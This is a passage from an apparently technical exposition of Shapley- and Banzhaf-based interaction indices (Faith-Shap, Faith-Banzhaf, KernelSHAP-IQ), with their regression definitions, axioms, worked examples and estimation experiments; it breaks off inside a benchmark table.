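If we fit a polynomial to a game by least squares, weighting all coalitions equally, its highest-order coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction indices. Tsai and colleagues use all the coefficients as scores, including the lower-order ones and the intercept. They call such an index faithful because the scores of all the groups inside a coalition add up to approximately the coalition's value. Their main proposal, Faith-Shap, keeps KernelSHAP's weights and efficiency constraint and adds regression columns for pairs and larger groups.

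### The definition

Let k be the highest order that the user wants to report, and let E(T) be the score of group T. The scores of a faithful index minimise

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} E(T)\Big)^2,$$

where μ(S) is a positive weight on coalition S and E(∅) is the intercept. Only the empty and full coalitions may have infinite weight, which means that the fit must match v exactly there. At k = 1, the Shapley kernel gives KernelSHAP's regression and equal weights give the Banzhaf regression.

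With four features and k = 2, the polynomial has eleven coefficients (one intercept, four single features and six pairs) and the game has sixteen values, so the fit usually leaves an error. At k = n there are as many coefficients as values, so the fit is exact and the scores are the Möbius coefficients whatever the weights. The same holds at any k if the game's Möbius coefficients above order k are all zero. The weights therefore affect only how the fit approximates effects above order k. In the running example, the fit always assigns the 2 and the 4 to {1} and {1, 2} respectively, and the weights affect only how it approximates the 12.

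### Equal weights and product weights

Hammer and Holzman solved the equal-weight problem for k = 1 and k = 2 in 1992. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens solved it for every k in *Equivalent representations of set functions* (2000):

$$E(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{T \supsetneq S,\; t > k} \binom{t-s-1}{k-s} \Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{t-s} a(T).$$

At order 2, the 12 adds 12/4 = 3 to every pair, −12 · 2/8 = −3 to every single feature, and 12 · 3/16 = 2.25 to the intercept. The pair {1, 2} scores 7 and the other pairs score 3. Feature 1 scores −1, and features 2, 3 and 4 each score −3.

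The negative single scores are easier to understand if we write the same polynomial around the point where every feature is half present. With $x_i = 1$ for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, the fit is

$$2.75 + 5.5\,(x_1 - \tfrac12) + 3.5\,(x_2 - \tfrac12) + 1.5\,(x_3 - \tfrac12) + 1.5\,(x_4 - \tfrac12) + 7\,(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) + \dots,$$

where the remaining five pair terms have coefficient 3. The single coefficients are now the Banzhaf values. Multiplying out the pair terms subtracts half of 7 + 3 + 3 from the 5.5 of feature 1, which leaves −1. So 5.5 is feature 1's effect in an average coalition, and −1 is the effect that the fit predicts when feature 1 joins the empty coalition. The true effect there is 2.

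Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, extend this to coalitions that are not equally likely. Each feature i is present independently with its own probability $p_i$, and the weight of a coalition is its probability,

$$\mu(S) = \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - p_i).$$

Products of the centred features $x_i - p_i$ are uncorrelated under these weights, which is why the one-feature regressions for weighted Banzhaf values were so simple. The solution is the equal-weight formula with $(1/2)^{t-s}$ replaced by the product of $p_i$ over the features in T but not in S. In centred form, the coefficient of a group is its expected discrete derivative when each other feature i is present with probability $p_i$. Marichal and Mathonet call this the weighted Banzhaf interaction index. The index does not depend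 on the order k, so going from order 2 to order 3 adds centred terms and leaves the old ones unchanged.

With p = 0.8 for every feature, the order-2 fit in the running example gives the pair {1, 2} a score of 11.68 and every other pair 7.68. Feature 1 scores −10.29, the other features score −12.29 each, and the intercept is 14.75. The fit approximates the game well near the full coalition, and for the full coalition itself it predicts 17.7 when the true value is 18. The scores are a poor guide to a feature's effect on its own, because the coalitions that could show that effect get almost no weight.

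Product weights also make it easy to measure how good the fit is. The share of v's variance that the order-k polynomial explains is the sum of the squared correlations between v and each group of up to k features. In the running example with equal weights, the share is 57% at order 1, 86% at order 2 and 97% at order 3. A low share at order 2 means that the pair scores leave out much of the model's behaviour.

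### Which weights satisfy the Shapley axioms

Every faithful index is linear. It is symmetric if and only if the weight of a coalition depends only on its size. The dummy axiom is more demanding. Suppose a feature d never changes the output. Then the coalitions S and S ∪ {d} have the same value, and the axiom requires a zero score for d and for every group that contains it. If those scores are zero, the regression reduces to a fit on the other n − 1 features, in which each coalition S of size s has weight $\mu_s + \mu_{s+1}$.

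The errors of this smaller fit balance. For finite weights, the weighted errors sum to zero over the coalitions that contain any given group of up to k features. The columns for groups that include d impose another condition, because they involve only coalitions with d. For groups of up to k − 1 other features, the errors must also balance when each coalition counts only with the share

$$r_s = \frac{\mu_{s+1}}{\mu_s + \mu_{s+1}}$$

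of its combined weight. If $r_s$ is a linear function of s, this happens automatically, because multiplying a polynomial of order k − 1 by the coalition's size gives a polynomial of order k at most, and the errors already balance for those.

A line has two parameters, and Theorem 16 of Tsai and colleagues finds just two degrees of freedom. It states that a faithful index with finite weights satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy if and only if

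$$\mu(S) \propto \sum_{i=s}^{n} (-1)^{i-s} \binom{n-s}{i-s}\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} \frac{g_1(g_1 - g_2) + j\,(g_2 - g_1^2)}{g_1 - g_2 + j\,(g_2 - g_1^2)}, \quad g_0 = 1,$$

for some $g_1 > g_2 > 0$ that make all the weights positive. Here $g_i$ is the total weight of the coalitions that contain a given group of i features, when all weights sum to 1. So the user chooses how often a single feature appears and how often a pair appears together, and the rest follows. If $g_2 = g_1^2$, features appear independently and the weights are product weights with $p = g_1$. If $g_2$ is larger, the weights are those of a two-step draw: first p from a beta distribution, then each feature with probability p.

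Theorem 17 adds generalised 2-efficiency, which requires the merging property of the Banzhaf interaction index only for the top-order scores. For three or more features, equal weights are then the only choice, and Tsai and colleagues call the resulting index Faith-Banzhaf. Its scores are the 2000 solution above, so the theorem gives an old formula a new justification. With product weights, a group S inside a larger group T receives a fraction $p^{t-s}$ of a(T). If two members of T merge, the merged player's score has one factor of p fewer than each of the two separate scores, so it equals their sum only if 1 = 2p, which gives the equal weights p = 1/2.

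Proposition 18 shows that a faithful index is efficient if and only if the empty and full coalitions both have infinite weight. Infinite weights suffice because they force the fit to match v on those two coalitions. For the converse, Tsai and colleagues take a game that is worth 1 for the full coalition and 0 otherwise, and fit it with k = n − 1. With finite weights, each coalition's error multiplied by its weight has the same non-zero magnitude, with a sign that alternates with coalition size, so the fit is not exact for any coalition. Similarly, the 12 in the running example makes an order-3 fit with equal weights miss each of the sixteen values by exactly 0.75.

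Once both ends have infinite weight, the line for $r_s$ has no freedom left. At s = 0, the empty coalition has infinite weight and {d} does not, so the share is 0. At s = n − 1, the full coalition has the infinite weight and the share is 1. The only line through both points is $r_s = s/(n-1)$, which means

$$\frac{\mu_{s+1}}{\mu_s} = \frac{s}{n-1-s}.$$

This recursion determines the weights between the two ends, up to a constant factor, and its solution is the Shapley kernel. With four features, the kernel weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 give shares of 1/3 and 2/3, as required. By Theorem 19, Faith-Shap, the faithful index with the Shapley kernel and infinite end weights, is the only faithful index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

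The uniqueness holds only among faithful indices. Shapley-Taylor and k-SII satisfy the same four axioms, but their scores do not minimise a weighted error of this form. The least-squares requirement singles out one index, as the interaction distribution axiom does for Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues consider it the more natural requirement because the Shapley value already meets it. That is a fair argument, though the Shapley value also satisfies the recursive and distribution axioms, which require nothing at order 1.

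### Faith-Shap on the running example

In terms of Möbius coefficients, the scores are

$$E(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\, \frac{s}{k+s} \binom{k}{s} \sum_{T \supsetneq S,\; t > k} \frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\, a(T).$$

At order 2, the 12 is multiplied by 1/2 · 3/5 = 0.3 for each pair, which gives 3.6, and by −2/3 · 3/10 = −0.2 for each single feature, which gives −2.4. The table also shows the equal-weight and p = 0.8 fits.

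| Weights (order 2) | Intercept | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4, each | Pair {1, 2} | Other five pairs, each | Fit for the full coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel (Faith-Shap) | 0 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Equal (Faith-Banzhaf) | 2.25 | −1 | −3 | 7 | 3 | 14.25 |
| Product, p = 0.8 | 14.75 | −10.29 | −12.29 | 11.68 | 7.68 | 17.67 |

Only the Faith-Shap scores add up to the 18 without an intercept, with −7.6 from the single features and 25.6 from the pairs. The Faith-Shap fit is 2.4 too low on every single feature, 1.2 too low on every pair and 3.6 too high on every coalition of three. As in the additive fit, the kernel-weighted errors have the same sum for every feature, taken over the coalitions that contain it. Here that sum is −1.65, and it is the same for every pair. Shifting credit between any two scores would therefore increase the weighted squared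 error.

The top-order scores are averages of discrete derivatives. At order 2, a derivative at a coalition of size t has weight

$$\frac{6\,(t+1)!\,(n-t-1)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The Faith-Shap score of the pair {1, 2} is also the average of the curve of expected derivatives introduced for the interaction indices, 4 + 12p², when p has density 6p(1 − p). The mean of p² under this density is 0.3, which again gives 7.6. At order k, the density is proportional to $p^{k-1}(1-p)^{k-1}$. It always has mean 1/2 and narrows as k grows, so the top-order scores of Faith-Shap move towards the Banzhaf interaction index. Those of Shapley-Taylor move towards the derivative at the empty coalition.

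A feature's single score is the starting height of a line fitted to its mean marginal contributions at each coalition size. For feature 1, these means are 2, 10/3, 14/3 and 18 at sizes 0 to 3, and their ordinary least-squares line starts at −0.4, the Faith-Shap score, and rises by 4.93 per step. The slope is the mean of the three pair scores that involve feature 1, and the line's average height is the Shapley value, 7. The fit implies these relations for any number of features. At order 1, the line is replaced by a constant, the Shapley value, and at order 3 by a parabola.

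For feature 3, the four means are 0, 0, 0 and 12. The last point tilts the best-fitting line, so the line starts at −2.4. The score is the line's value at the empty coalition, so it is negative even though feature 3 never lowers the output. For a user who wants one number per feature, the average height of the line is a better choice.

### When indices disagree about the sign

In the game on eleven people, where each pair subtracts p and one person alone earns nothing, this choice can change the sign of a pair's score. The polynomial with 1 per person and −p per pair matches v on all but the eleven one-person coalitions out of 2,048, so it is reasonable to expect a pair score near −p. At p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives −0.091, SII gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. A user would conclude from Faith-Shap that colleagues get in each other's way, from SII that they do not interact, and from Shapley-Taylor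 that they help each other.

At p = 0.1, a pair's derivative is 1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with more, and SII gives the ten sizes equal weight:

$$\frac{1.9 - 1.1 - 8 \cdot 0.1}{10} = 0.$$

Every index here is a weighted average of the same derivatives, so its score for a pair is −p + 2w₀ − w₁, where w₀ and w₁ are the total weights it gives to coalitions of size 0 and size 1.

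| Index at order 2 | Weight on size 0 | Weight on size 1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 2/11 | 9/55 | −p + 1/5 |
| SII | 1/10 | 1/10 | −p + 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/22 | 9/110 | −p + 1/110 |
| Banzhaf interaction and Faith-Banzhaf | 1/512 | 9/512 | −p − 7/512 |

Shapley-Taylor indicates synergy for any p below 0.2, and SII does so for any p below 0.1. For single people, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, close to the 1 that each person contributes in any larger group. As a result, it predicts poorly for one person alone, giving 0.95 when the true value is 0.

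The same thing happens in a game with positive interactions. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), except that a single turbine is free because the family already owns one. (Tsai and colleagues' printed formula for v has the wrong sign on the logarithm, but their reported scores follow the cost function.) After the second turbine, each one costs less than the one before, so the pair scores should be slightly positive. Faith-Shap gives 0.07 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.09, but SII gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. The free turbine makes the derivative at the empty coalition −4.2, which dominates the SII and Shapley-Taylor averages.

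Both games are irregular at coalitions of one person, the worst size for Shapley-Taylor. Suppose instead that the eleven people earn the regular payoff at every size except ten, where they earn 1 less. Shapley-Taylor then returns exactly 1 per person and −p per pair, because its order-2 scores do not depend on coalitions of ten in this game. Faith-Shap still returns 0.95 and −p + 1/110, because its weights are symmetric between small and large coalitions. Faith-Shap's advantage is that an irregularity at any one size changes its scores little, though it is not the most accurate index on every game.

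A faithful fit can also miss interactions. In the majority vote of three, Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, because the best pairwise approximation under the Shapley kernel is additive. Dhamdhere and colleagues' complaint about the SII zero also applies here.

### Estimating Faith-Shap from a sample

Like KernelSHAP, the estimator samples coalitions from the same distribution and fits the empty and full coalitions exactly. Its regression has a column for every group of up to k features, which is 1 for coalitions that include the whole group and 0 for the others. The efficiency constraint applies to the sum of all the groups' scores.

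In their experiments, Tsai and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the scores' absolute values and sets many small scores to zero. The penalty helps when few groups matter, as one would expect when the groups are pairs of words. It also makes the estimator inconsistent, because a fixed penalty shrinks the scores even after every coalition has been evaluated.

In their main test, Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT sentiment classifier on 50 film reviews of 15 words each, deleting the words outside each coalition. With 15 words there are 32,768 coalitions, few enough to compute every index exactly. In the second test, they explained an XGBoost model on bank marketing data with 17 features. They counted the evaluations each method needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001.

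| Index and estimator | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, penalised regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, random orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII, random orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap needed about a third as many evaluations as Shapley-Taylor on the reviews and about an eighth as many on the bank data. It was also more accurate on artificial games with 70 and 90 features. These games were built from at most a few dozen random terms, which suits the penalty.

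Each method estimates its own index, and its error is the distance to the exact values of that index, so these numbers do not compare three ways of computing the same thing. An index with smaller scores can meet a fixed tolerance more easily. In the review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", for example, the pair "Never, forgot" scores 0.82 under Faith-Shap, 1.08 under Shapley-Taylor and 1.17 under SII. The tolerance is also loose. Tsai and colleagues list the largest Faith-Shap scores for a 14-word review, and reporting zero for all 91 of its pairs would give an average squared error between 0.002 and 0.004.

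The comparison also changes both the index and the estimation method, since it estimates Faith-Shap by regression and the other indices by sampling orderings. The result shows that regression with a penalty is an efficient way to estimate pair scores, but not that Faith-Shap is inherently easier to estimate than SII. Showing that would require estimating SII by regression too. The test leaves out the single-word scores because those of Shapley-Taylor need only one evaluation per word.

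### Objections to faithful scores

Faith-Shap scores change with the order that the user chooses to report:

| Order k | Feature 3 | Pair {3, 4} | Pair {1, 2} | Each triple | Kernel-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – | – | 159 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 3.6 | 7.6 | – | 19.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pair {3, 4} is synergistic at order 2, redundant at order 3 and without interaction at order 4, the same sequence of signs that k-SII produces. Tsai and colleagues regard this dependence on k as a strength, because an index must take account of which groups it reports in order to divide a total among them. Regression coefficients can change in the same way when a column is added. But the dependence also means that a user cannot read an order-2 score as a fact about the two features alone. The error of the fit, given in the last column,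 helps a user interpret the scores and is worth reporting with them. In this game, an additive explanation misses a lot, pairs remove most of the error, and triples remove nearly all of it.

The lower-order scores can also put negative weight on some marginal contributions. Tsai and colleagues prove that the top-order scores are averages of discrete derivatives with positive weights, but leave open what holds for the lower orders. At order 2 with four features, the total weights on a feature's marginal contributions to coalitions of sizes 0 to 3 are 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, which sum to 1. Raising the output of the full coalition therefore lowers every single-feature score, which cannot happen with Shapley values or SII. This is a reason to prefer those two for interpreting each score on its own, even though a faithful index is better suited to reproducing the model by adding the scores together.

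The word "faithful" also depends on the weights. For the running example at order 2, the total squared errors of four indices, each read as a polynomial, are:

| Index | Error under the Shapley kernel | Error under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 19.8 | 83.5 |
| k-SII | 21 | 96 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 39 | 168 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | infinite | 45 |

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf each have the lowest error under their own weights, because they are defined to minimize it. Faith-Banzhaf has infinite error under the Shapley kernel because it is off by 3.75 on the full coalition, which has infinite weight. Faith-Shap is only slightly more accurate than k-SII on this game, so a user who already has k-SII scores would gain little by switching.

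Different weights can also change the sign of a score. For the majority vote, Marichal and Mathonet find that a pair scores 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third voter is present, so the score is positive if that voter is usually absent and negative if usually present. Scores also depend on how error is measured. For graded inputs, where a feature can be partly present, Marichal and Mathonet minimise the squared error over the whole range from 0 to 1 and combine features by taking the minimum. In the running example, this gives {1, 2} a score of 7.43, compared with 7.6 for Faith-Shap and 7 for Faith-Banzhaf.

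The axioms do not determine which coalitions matter for a given model. If users need the scores to add up to the prediction, efficiency determines the weights, but the resulting Shapley kernel puts much of its weight on coalitions with very few features, where a text or image model sees inputs unlike its training data. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) therefore gives up efficiency and fits with product weights, whose p can be set above 1/2 to favor coalitions that keep most of the image and caption.

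## KernelSHAP-IQ: regression for the Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages a group's discrete derivatives, weighting every coalition size equally. Until 2024, no known regression returned it, although regressions existed for related indices. Regression with the Shapley kernel gives the Shapley value, regression with equal weights gives the Banzhaf interaction index, and Faith-Shap is defined by a regression. Marichal and Mathonet came close in 2010 by interpreting SII as an average of weighted Banzhaf interaction indices. Each of those indices is a regression coefficient, but the average is over infinitely many regressions, one for each probability p.

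The gap mattered in practice because KernelSHAP's accuracy comes from its regression, while estimators of SII had to rely on averages. It was also one reason Tsai and colleagues proposed a new index. Fumagalli and colleagues closed the gap for pairs with KernelSHAP-IQ. Their method first fits the Shapley values, then regresses the residual on columns for pairs, the remaining residual on columns for triples, and so on up to the order the user wants.

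### What a pair score adds to the additive fit

k-SII turns SII scores into an approximation of the game, in which the value of a coalition T is the sum of all the scores inside T. At order 2, each feature's score already has half of its pair scores subtracted. A pair {i, j} then contributes 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 if T contains both features, −1/2 if T contains exactly one, and 0 if it contains neither. Hence

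$$\hat v_2(T) = \sum_{i \in T} \phi_i \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{|\{i,j\} \cap T| = 1} I_{\text{SII}}(ij).$$

A positive pair score lowers the approximation for coalitions that contain only one member of the pair and leaves it unchanged for those that contain both. This is because each member's Shapley value already includes half of any effect that belongs to the pair alone, so the additive fit is right when both are present and too high by half the effect when only one is.

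Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the same thing happens at every order. Going from order k − 1 to order k adds one term for each group of k features and leaves all earlier terms alone:

$$\hat v_k(T) = \hat v_{k-1}(T) + \sum_{|S| = k} \lambda(k, |S \cap T|)\, I_{\text{SII}}(S), \qquad \lambda(k, \ell) = \sum_{r=1}^{\ell} \binom{\ell}{r} B_{k-r}.$$

The $B$'s are the Bernoulli numbers from the definition of k-SII. The factor λ depends only on how many members of the group are in the coalition:

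| Members of the group present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 0 | 1 | | | |
| Pair | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | | |
| Triple | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 | |
| Group of four | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, the SII scores are 7, 5, 3 and 3 for single features, 8 for {1, 2}, 4 for each other pair, 6 for each triple and 12 for the full set. The table gives the part of v that the approximation misses after each order.

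| Coalition | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | −5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} or {4} | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} or {3, 4} | −6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the other four pairs | −8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 4} | −9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3, 4} or {2, 3, 4} | −11 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who moves from pairs to triples keeps every SII score already computed and adds a layer, whereas Faith-Shap needs a new fit.

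### Regression on the residual

So far the SII scores were known and the formula assembled them. KernelSHAP-IQ runs it backwards, treating the scores of order k as unknown coefficients. Write $y_k(T) = v(T) - \hat v_{k-1}(T)$ for the residual, with $y_1 = v$ and v(∅) = 0. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{T \subseteq N} \mu_k(|T|) \Big( y_k(T) - \sum_{|S|=k} \lambda(k, |S \cap T|)\, \beta_S \Big)^2, \qquad \mu_k(t) = \begin{cases} \binom{n-2k}{t-k}^{-1} & k \le t \le n-k, \\ \mu_\infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

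where $\mu_\infty$ is a very large number. At k = 1 the weights are KernelSHAP's. Lundberg and Lee had argued that a huge weight on the full coalition enforces efficiency, and Fumagalli and colleagues supply the missing proof: as $\mu_\infty$ goes to infinity, the solution goes to the Shapley values.

The new result, Theorem 3.7, is that for any game with at least four features, the solution of the order-2 regression converges to the pairwise SII scores as $\mu_\infty$ goes to infinity.

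The finite weights come from comparing two ways of writing the same scores. SII is a weighted sum of the values v(T), and a coalition of size t that contains r members of the group has the weight

$$(-1)^{k-r}\, \frac{(n-k-t+r)!\,(t-r)!}{(n-k+1)!}.$$

For r from 0 to k, all these weights share the factor $(n-k-t)!\,(t-k)!$, which is proportional to $1/\binom{n-2k}{t-k}$. In least squares, a row's weight scales its influence on every coefficient equally, so the shared factor is the natural candidate for that weight. With ten features, the order-2 weights are 1, 1/6, 1/15 and 1/20 for coalitions of two, three, four and five features, then rise symmetrically back to 1 for coalitions of eight. This argument only suggests the weights, so the theorem needs a separate proof.

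The proof works because the columns are so regular. Each entry of the matrix $X^\top W X$ belongs to two pairs of features, and it depends only on whether the pairs share two, one or no features. The inverse has the same structure, and in the limit its entries are

$$\frac{1}{n-1}, \qquad -\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}, \qquad \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}$$

for two, one and no shared features. Multiplying by the rest of the least-squares formula gives the SII weight of every coalition. For the coalitions with infinite weight, the calculation is delicate, because a weight that grows without bound multiplies a difference that shrinks to zero.

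### Infinite weights that no fit can satisfy

At order 1, an exact efficiency constraint can replace the infinite weight on the full coalition. At order 2, the coalitions with one feature and those with n − 1 features also have infinite weight, and Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the same replacement fails for them. The coalition {ℓ} and its complement split the same pairs, so the fit must give both the same value, but their residuals usually differ. In the example, the residuals are −5 for {1} and −11 for {2, 3, 4}, and no set of pair scores can match both.

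The limit exists anyway, because the sum of two equally weighted squared errors is smallest at the midpoint. As $\mu_\infty$ grows, the fitted value on both coalitions approaches −8, leaving an error of 3 on each. The solution converges even though the weighted error grows without bound.

An exact constraint does exist, though on averages instead of individual values. Setting the fit for {ℓ} equal to the midpoint of the two residuals makes the Shapley values cancel, and the requirement becomes

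$$\sum_{j \ne \ell} I_{\text{SII}}(\ell j) = \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{\ell\})\big] - v(\{\ell\}).$$

So a feature's pair scores must add up to its marginal contribution when it joins last, minus its marginal contribution when it joins first. For feature 1 this is 18 − 2 = 16, which matches 8 + 4 + 4. For feature 3 it is 12 − 0 = 12, which matches 4 + 4 + 4. SII has this property in every game because it splits the coefficient a(T) equally among the t − 1 pairs in T that contain ℓ. An implementation could therefore replace the large number with these n linear constraints and avoid the rounding errors that weights of a million can cause.

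With four features, the constraints leave two of the six pair scores free. The six remaining coalitions, those of size two, each have weight 1 and determine these two scores. The SII fit is off by 2 on all six. Any change to the scores that satisfies the constraints raises the fitted values on some of these coalitions by as much as it lowers them on others, so it can only increase the sum of squared errors.

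Fumagalli and colleagues call the resulting approximation optimal, but it is optimal only in a limited sense. The pair scores are the best correction, under weights specific to order 2, to an additive fit whose coefficients are the Shapley values. They do not give the best order-2 polynomial under any single set of weights applied to the whole game. Under the Shapley kernel, Faith-Shap gives the best such polynomial. KernelSHAP-IQ computes SII by regression but does not make SII a faithful index.

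### Triples and larger groups

For order 3 and above, Fumagalli and colleagues could not find closed-form solutions and offer two conjectures, both for games with at least 2k features. (With fewer, no coalition would have a finite weight.) Conjecture 3.8 extends the pattern of the inverse matrix. In the limit, its entry for two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ of size k should be

$$\frac{(-1)^{k-c}}{n-k+1} \binom{n-k}{k-c}^{-1}, \qquad c = |S_1 \cap S_2|.$$

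At k = 2 this gives the three entries above. Conjecture 3.9 is about the scores themselves and does not just extend Theorem 3.7 to larger k. From order 3 on, the regression gives correct weights only to coalitions with between k and n − k features, and its target is set to zero on smaller and larger ones. Under the conjecture, the scores are the regression's solution plus the residuals on those smaller and larger coalitions, each multiplied by its known SII weight.

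The plain regression fails at order 3, for example, in a game with six features that is worth 1 when features 1 to 5 are all present and 0 otherwise. Each triple among those five has an SII score of 1/3. After orders 1 and 2, the residual is 0.3 on {1} and −0.3 on its complement. The triple columns take opposite values on a coalition and its complement, so a fit could match both residuals, but the SII scores give 1/3 and −1/3. On {1, 2} and its complement, the residuals are 0.35 and 0.15. The closest fit with opposite values is 0.1 and −0.1, but the SII scores give 1/6 and −1/6. For each of these coalitions, shrinking all ten triple scores by a tenth would reduce the sum of the squared errors on the coalition and its complement, and it would not increase that sum for any other coalition of infinite weight. The true SII scores therefore cannot be the solution.

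Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that a different choice of infinite weights might remove the need for the correction. This game rules out the simplest version of that idea, in which a coalition and its complement get the same weight, because the shrunken scores fit better however the large weights vary with coalition size.

The evidence for the conjectures is numerical. Fumagalli and colleagues checked them for every number of features from 2 to 11 and every order up to half that number (at most 5). For Conjecture 3.8, they set $\mu_\infty$ to ten million, inverted the matrix numerically and compared it with the formula. For Conjecture 3.9, they generated ten random games with 1,000 interactions each and compared the conjectured scores with the exact ones. The mean squared difference was below $10^{-10}$ throughout. Both sides of Conjecture 3.9 are linear in the game, so a mismatch at a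 given size and order would almost certainly show up in a single random game. The checks are therefore strong for up to 11 features. No comparable checks cover the larger games for which people need an estimator, although the formulas vary so regularly with n that a failure at 12 would be surprising. As of October 2026, no proof or counterexample appears to have been published.

### The algorithm on a sample

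KernelSHAP-IQ replaces the sums over all coalitions with a weighted sample:

1. Draw coalitions with the Shapley kernel's probabilities and evaluate v on each.
2. Estimate the Shapley values by weighted least squares, as in KernelSHAP.
3. Subtract the additive fit from the sampled values.
4. Regress the residual on the pair columns with the order-2 weights, using a million in place of infinity.
5. Subtract the pair terms and repeat for the next order, adding the separate correction from order 3 on.
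6. Combine the SII estimates into k-SII scores.

All orders share one sample, so estimating triples as well as pairs requires no extra model evaluations. The weights differ by order, so each sampled row enters the regression with its order-specific weight divided by the probability of drawing that coalition.

The sampling also treats the smallest and largest coalitions separately. If the expected number of draws at some size exceeds the number of coalitions of that size, the algorithm evaluates all of them and samples only the sizes in between. With 14 features, evaluating the empty and full coalitions and those with one or thirteen features takes about 30 evaluations, but the rule includes them all only once the budget reaches roughly 85. At a budget of about 690, it also includes all those with two or twelve. This suits the order-2 regression well, because the coalitions with one and n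 − 1 features have infinite weight. Once all of them are in the sample, every feature's pair scores add up to the right total. If the algorithm draws the same coalition twice, it increases the coalition's weight and does not count the repeat against the budget.

Fumagalli and colleagues note a weakness of working order by order, which is that poor estimates at a low order damage the residuals that all higher orders depend on. For pairs of features, errors in the Shapley estimates cancel when the sample contains a coalition and its complement with equal weight. The two coalitions have identical order-2 columns, so the fit depends only on the sum of their residuals. Their additive fits always add up to v(N), however badly the regression has divided the credit among the features, so the errors don't affect that sum.

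Errors in the Shapley values do not cancel for coalitions whose complement is missing, and the published sampling routine does not draw complements together in its random part. Drawing each coalition with its complement would stop the errors from spreading to order 2, but the two coalitions would then provide one equation for the pair scores instead of two. At order 3 the columns have opposite signs on complements, so pairing removes errors in the pair scores but not errors in the Shapley values.

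### The inconsistent variant

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a shortcut that fits all orders at once. It puts the same Bernoulli-weighted columns for single features, pairs and larger groups in one regression with the ordinary KernelSHAP weights. They call it inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ because it does not return SII even when it evaluates every coalition.

The variant instead returns scores that become Faith-Shap scores after aggregation. The aggregation from SII to k-SII is a reversible change of coefficients, so with these columns the regression searches the same polynomials as Faith-Shap, with the same weights and constraints, and must find the same one. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the variant as related but not equivalent to Faith-Shap, which is true of the numbers it reports as SII. In the running example, it reports 7.6 for the pair {1, 2} and 3.6 for every other pair, where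 SII gives 8 and 4.

Its estimates for single features are 7, 5, 3 and 3, which are the exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues reported this as a curious observation from their experiments. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) later proved it for a closely related regression, $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP, at orders 2 and 3, and *PolySHAP* (2026) proved it at every order. That regression fits the same class of functions, so the proofs also explain the observation.

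The size of the inconsistency depends on which effects the model has. At order 2, a group of t features with coefficient a(T) adds a(T)/(t − 1) to the SII score of each of its pairs, but 6a(T)/(t(t + 1)) to the score from the single regression:

| Size of the group | Share for each pair under SII | Share in the single regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
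| 10 | 0.111 | 0.055 |

The two agree exactly on games with no effects above order 3, and they differ more as larger groups matter more. For a model dominated by pairs and triples, the shortcut's bias may be too small to notice.

With few evaluations, the shortcut is often more accurate than the consistent algorithm, probably because it estimates all orders together. The consistent algorithm's regression for the Shapley values has no columns for pairs, so pair effects act as noise, and some of that noise passes into the later steps. A small bias is worth accepting for lower variance until the sample is large enough for the variance to fall below the bias.

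### Accuracy in the 2024 experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues compared both variants with three estimators that work by averaging: permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, which reweights every evaluation for every score, and SVARM-IQ, which also averages separately within groups of similar coalitions. They used seven benchmarks with 8 to 40 features. For six, they computed the exact scores by evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, up to 65,536 per input. The seventh consists of synthetic games with known Möbius coefficients, so the exact scores follow from a formula. They measured the mean squared error and the precision at ten, the share of the ten largest interactions (by absolute value) that an estimator identifies correctly.

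| Benchmark | Model | Features | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | small neural network | 8 | both variants clearly ahead |
| Bike rental | XGBoost | 12 | both variants clearly ahead |
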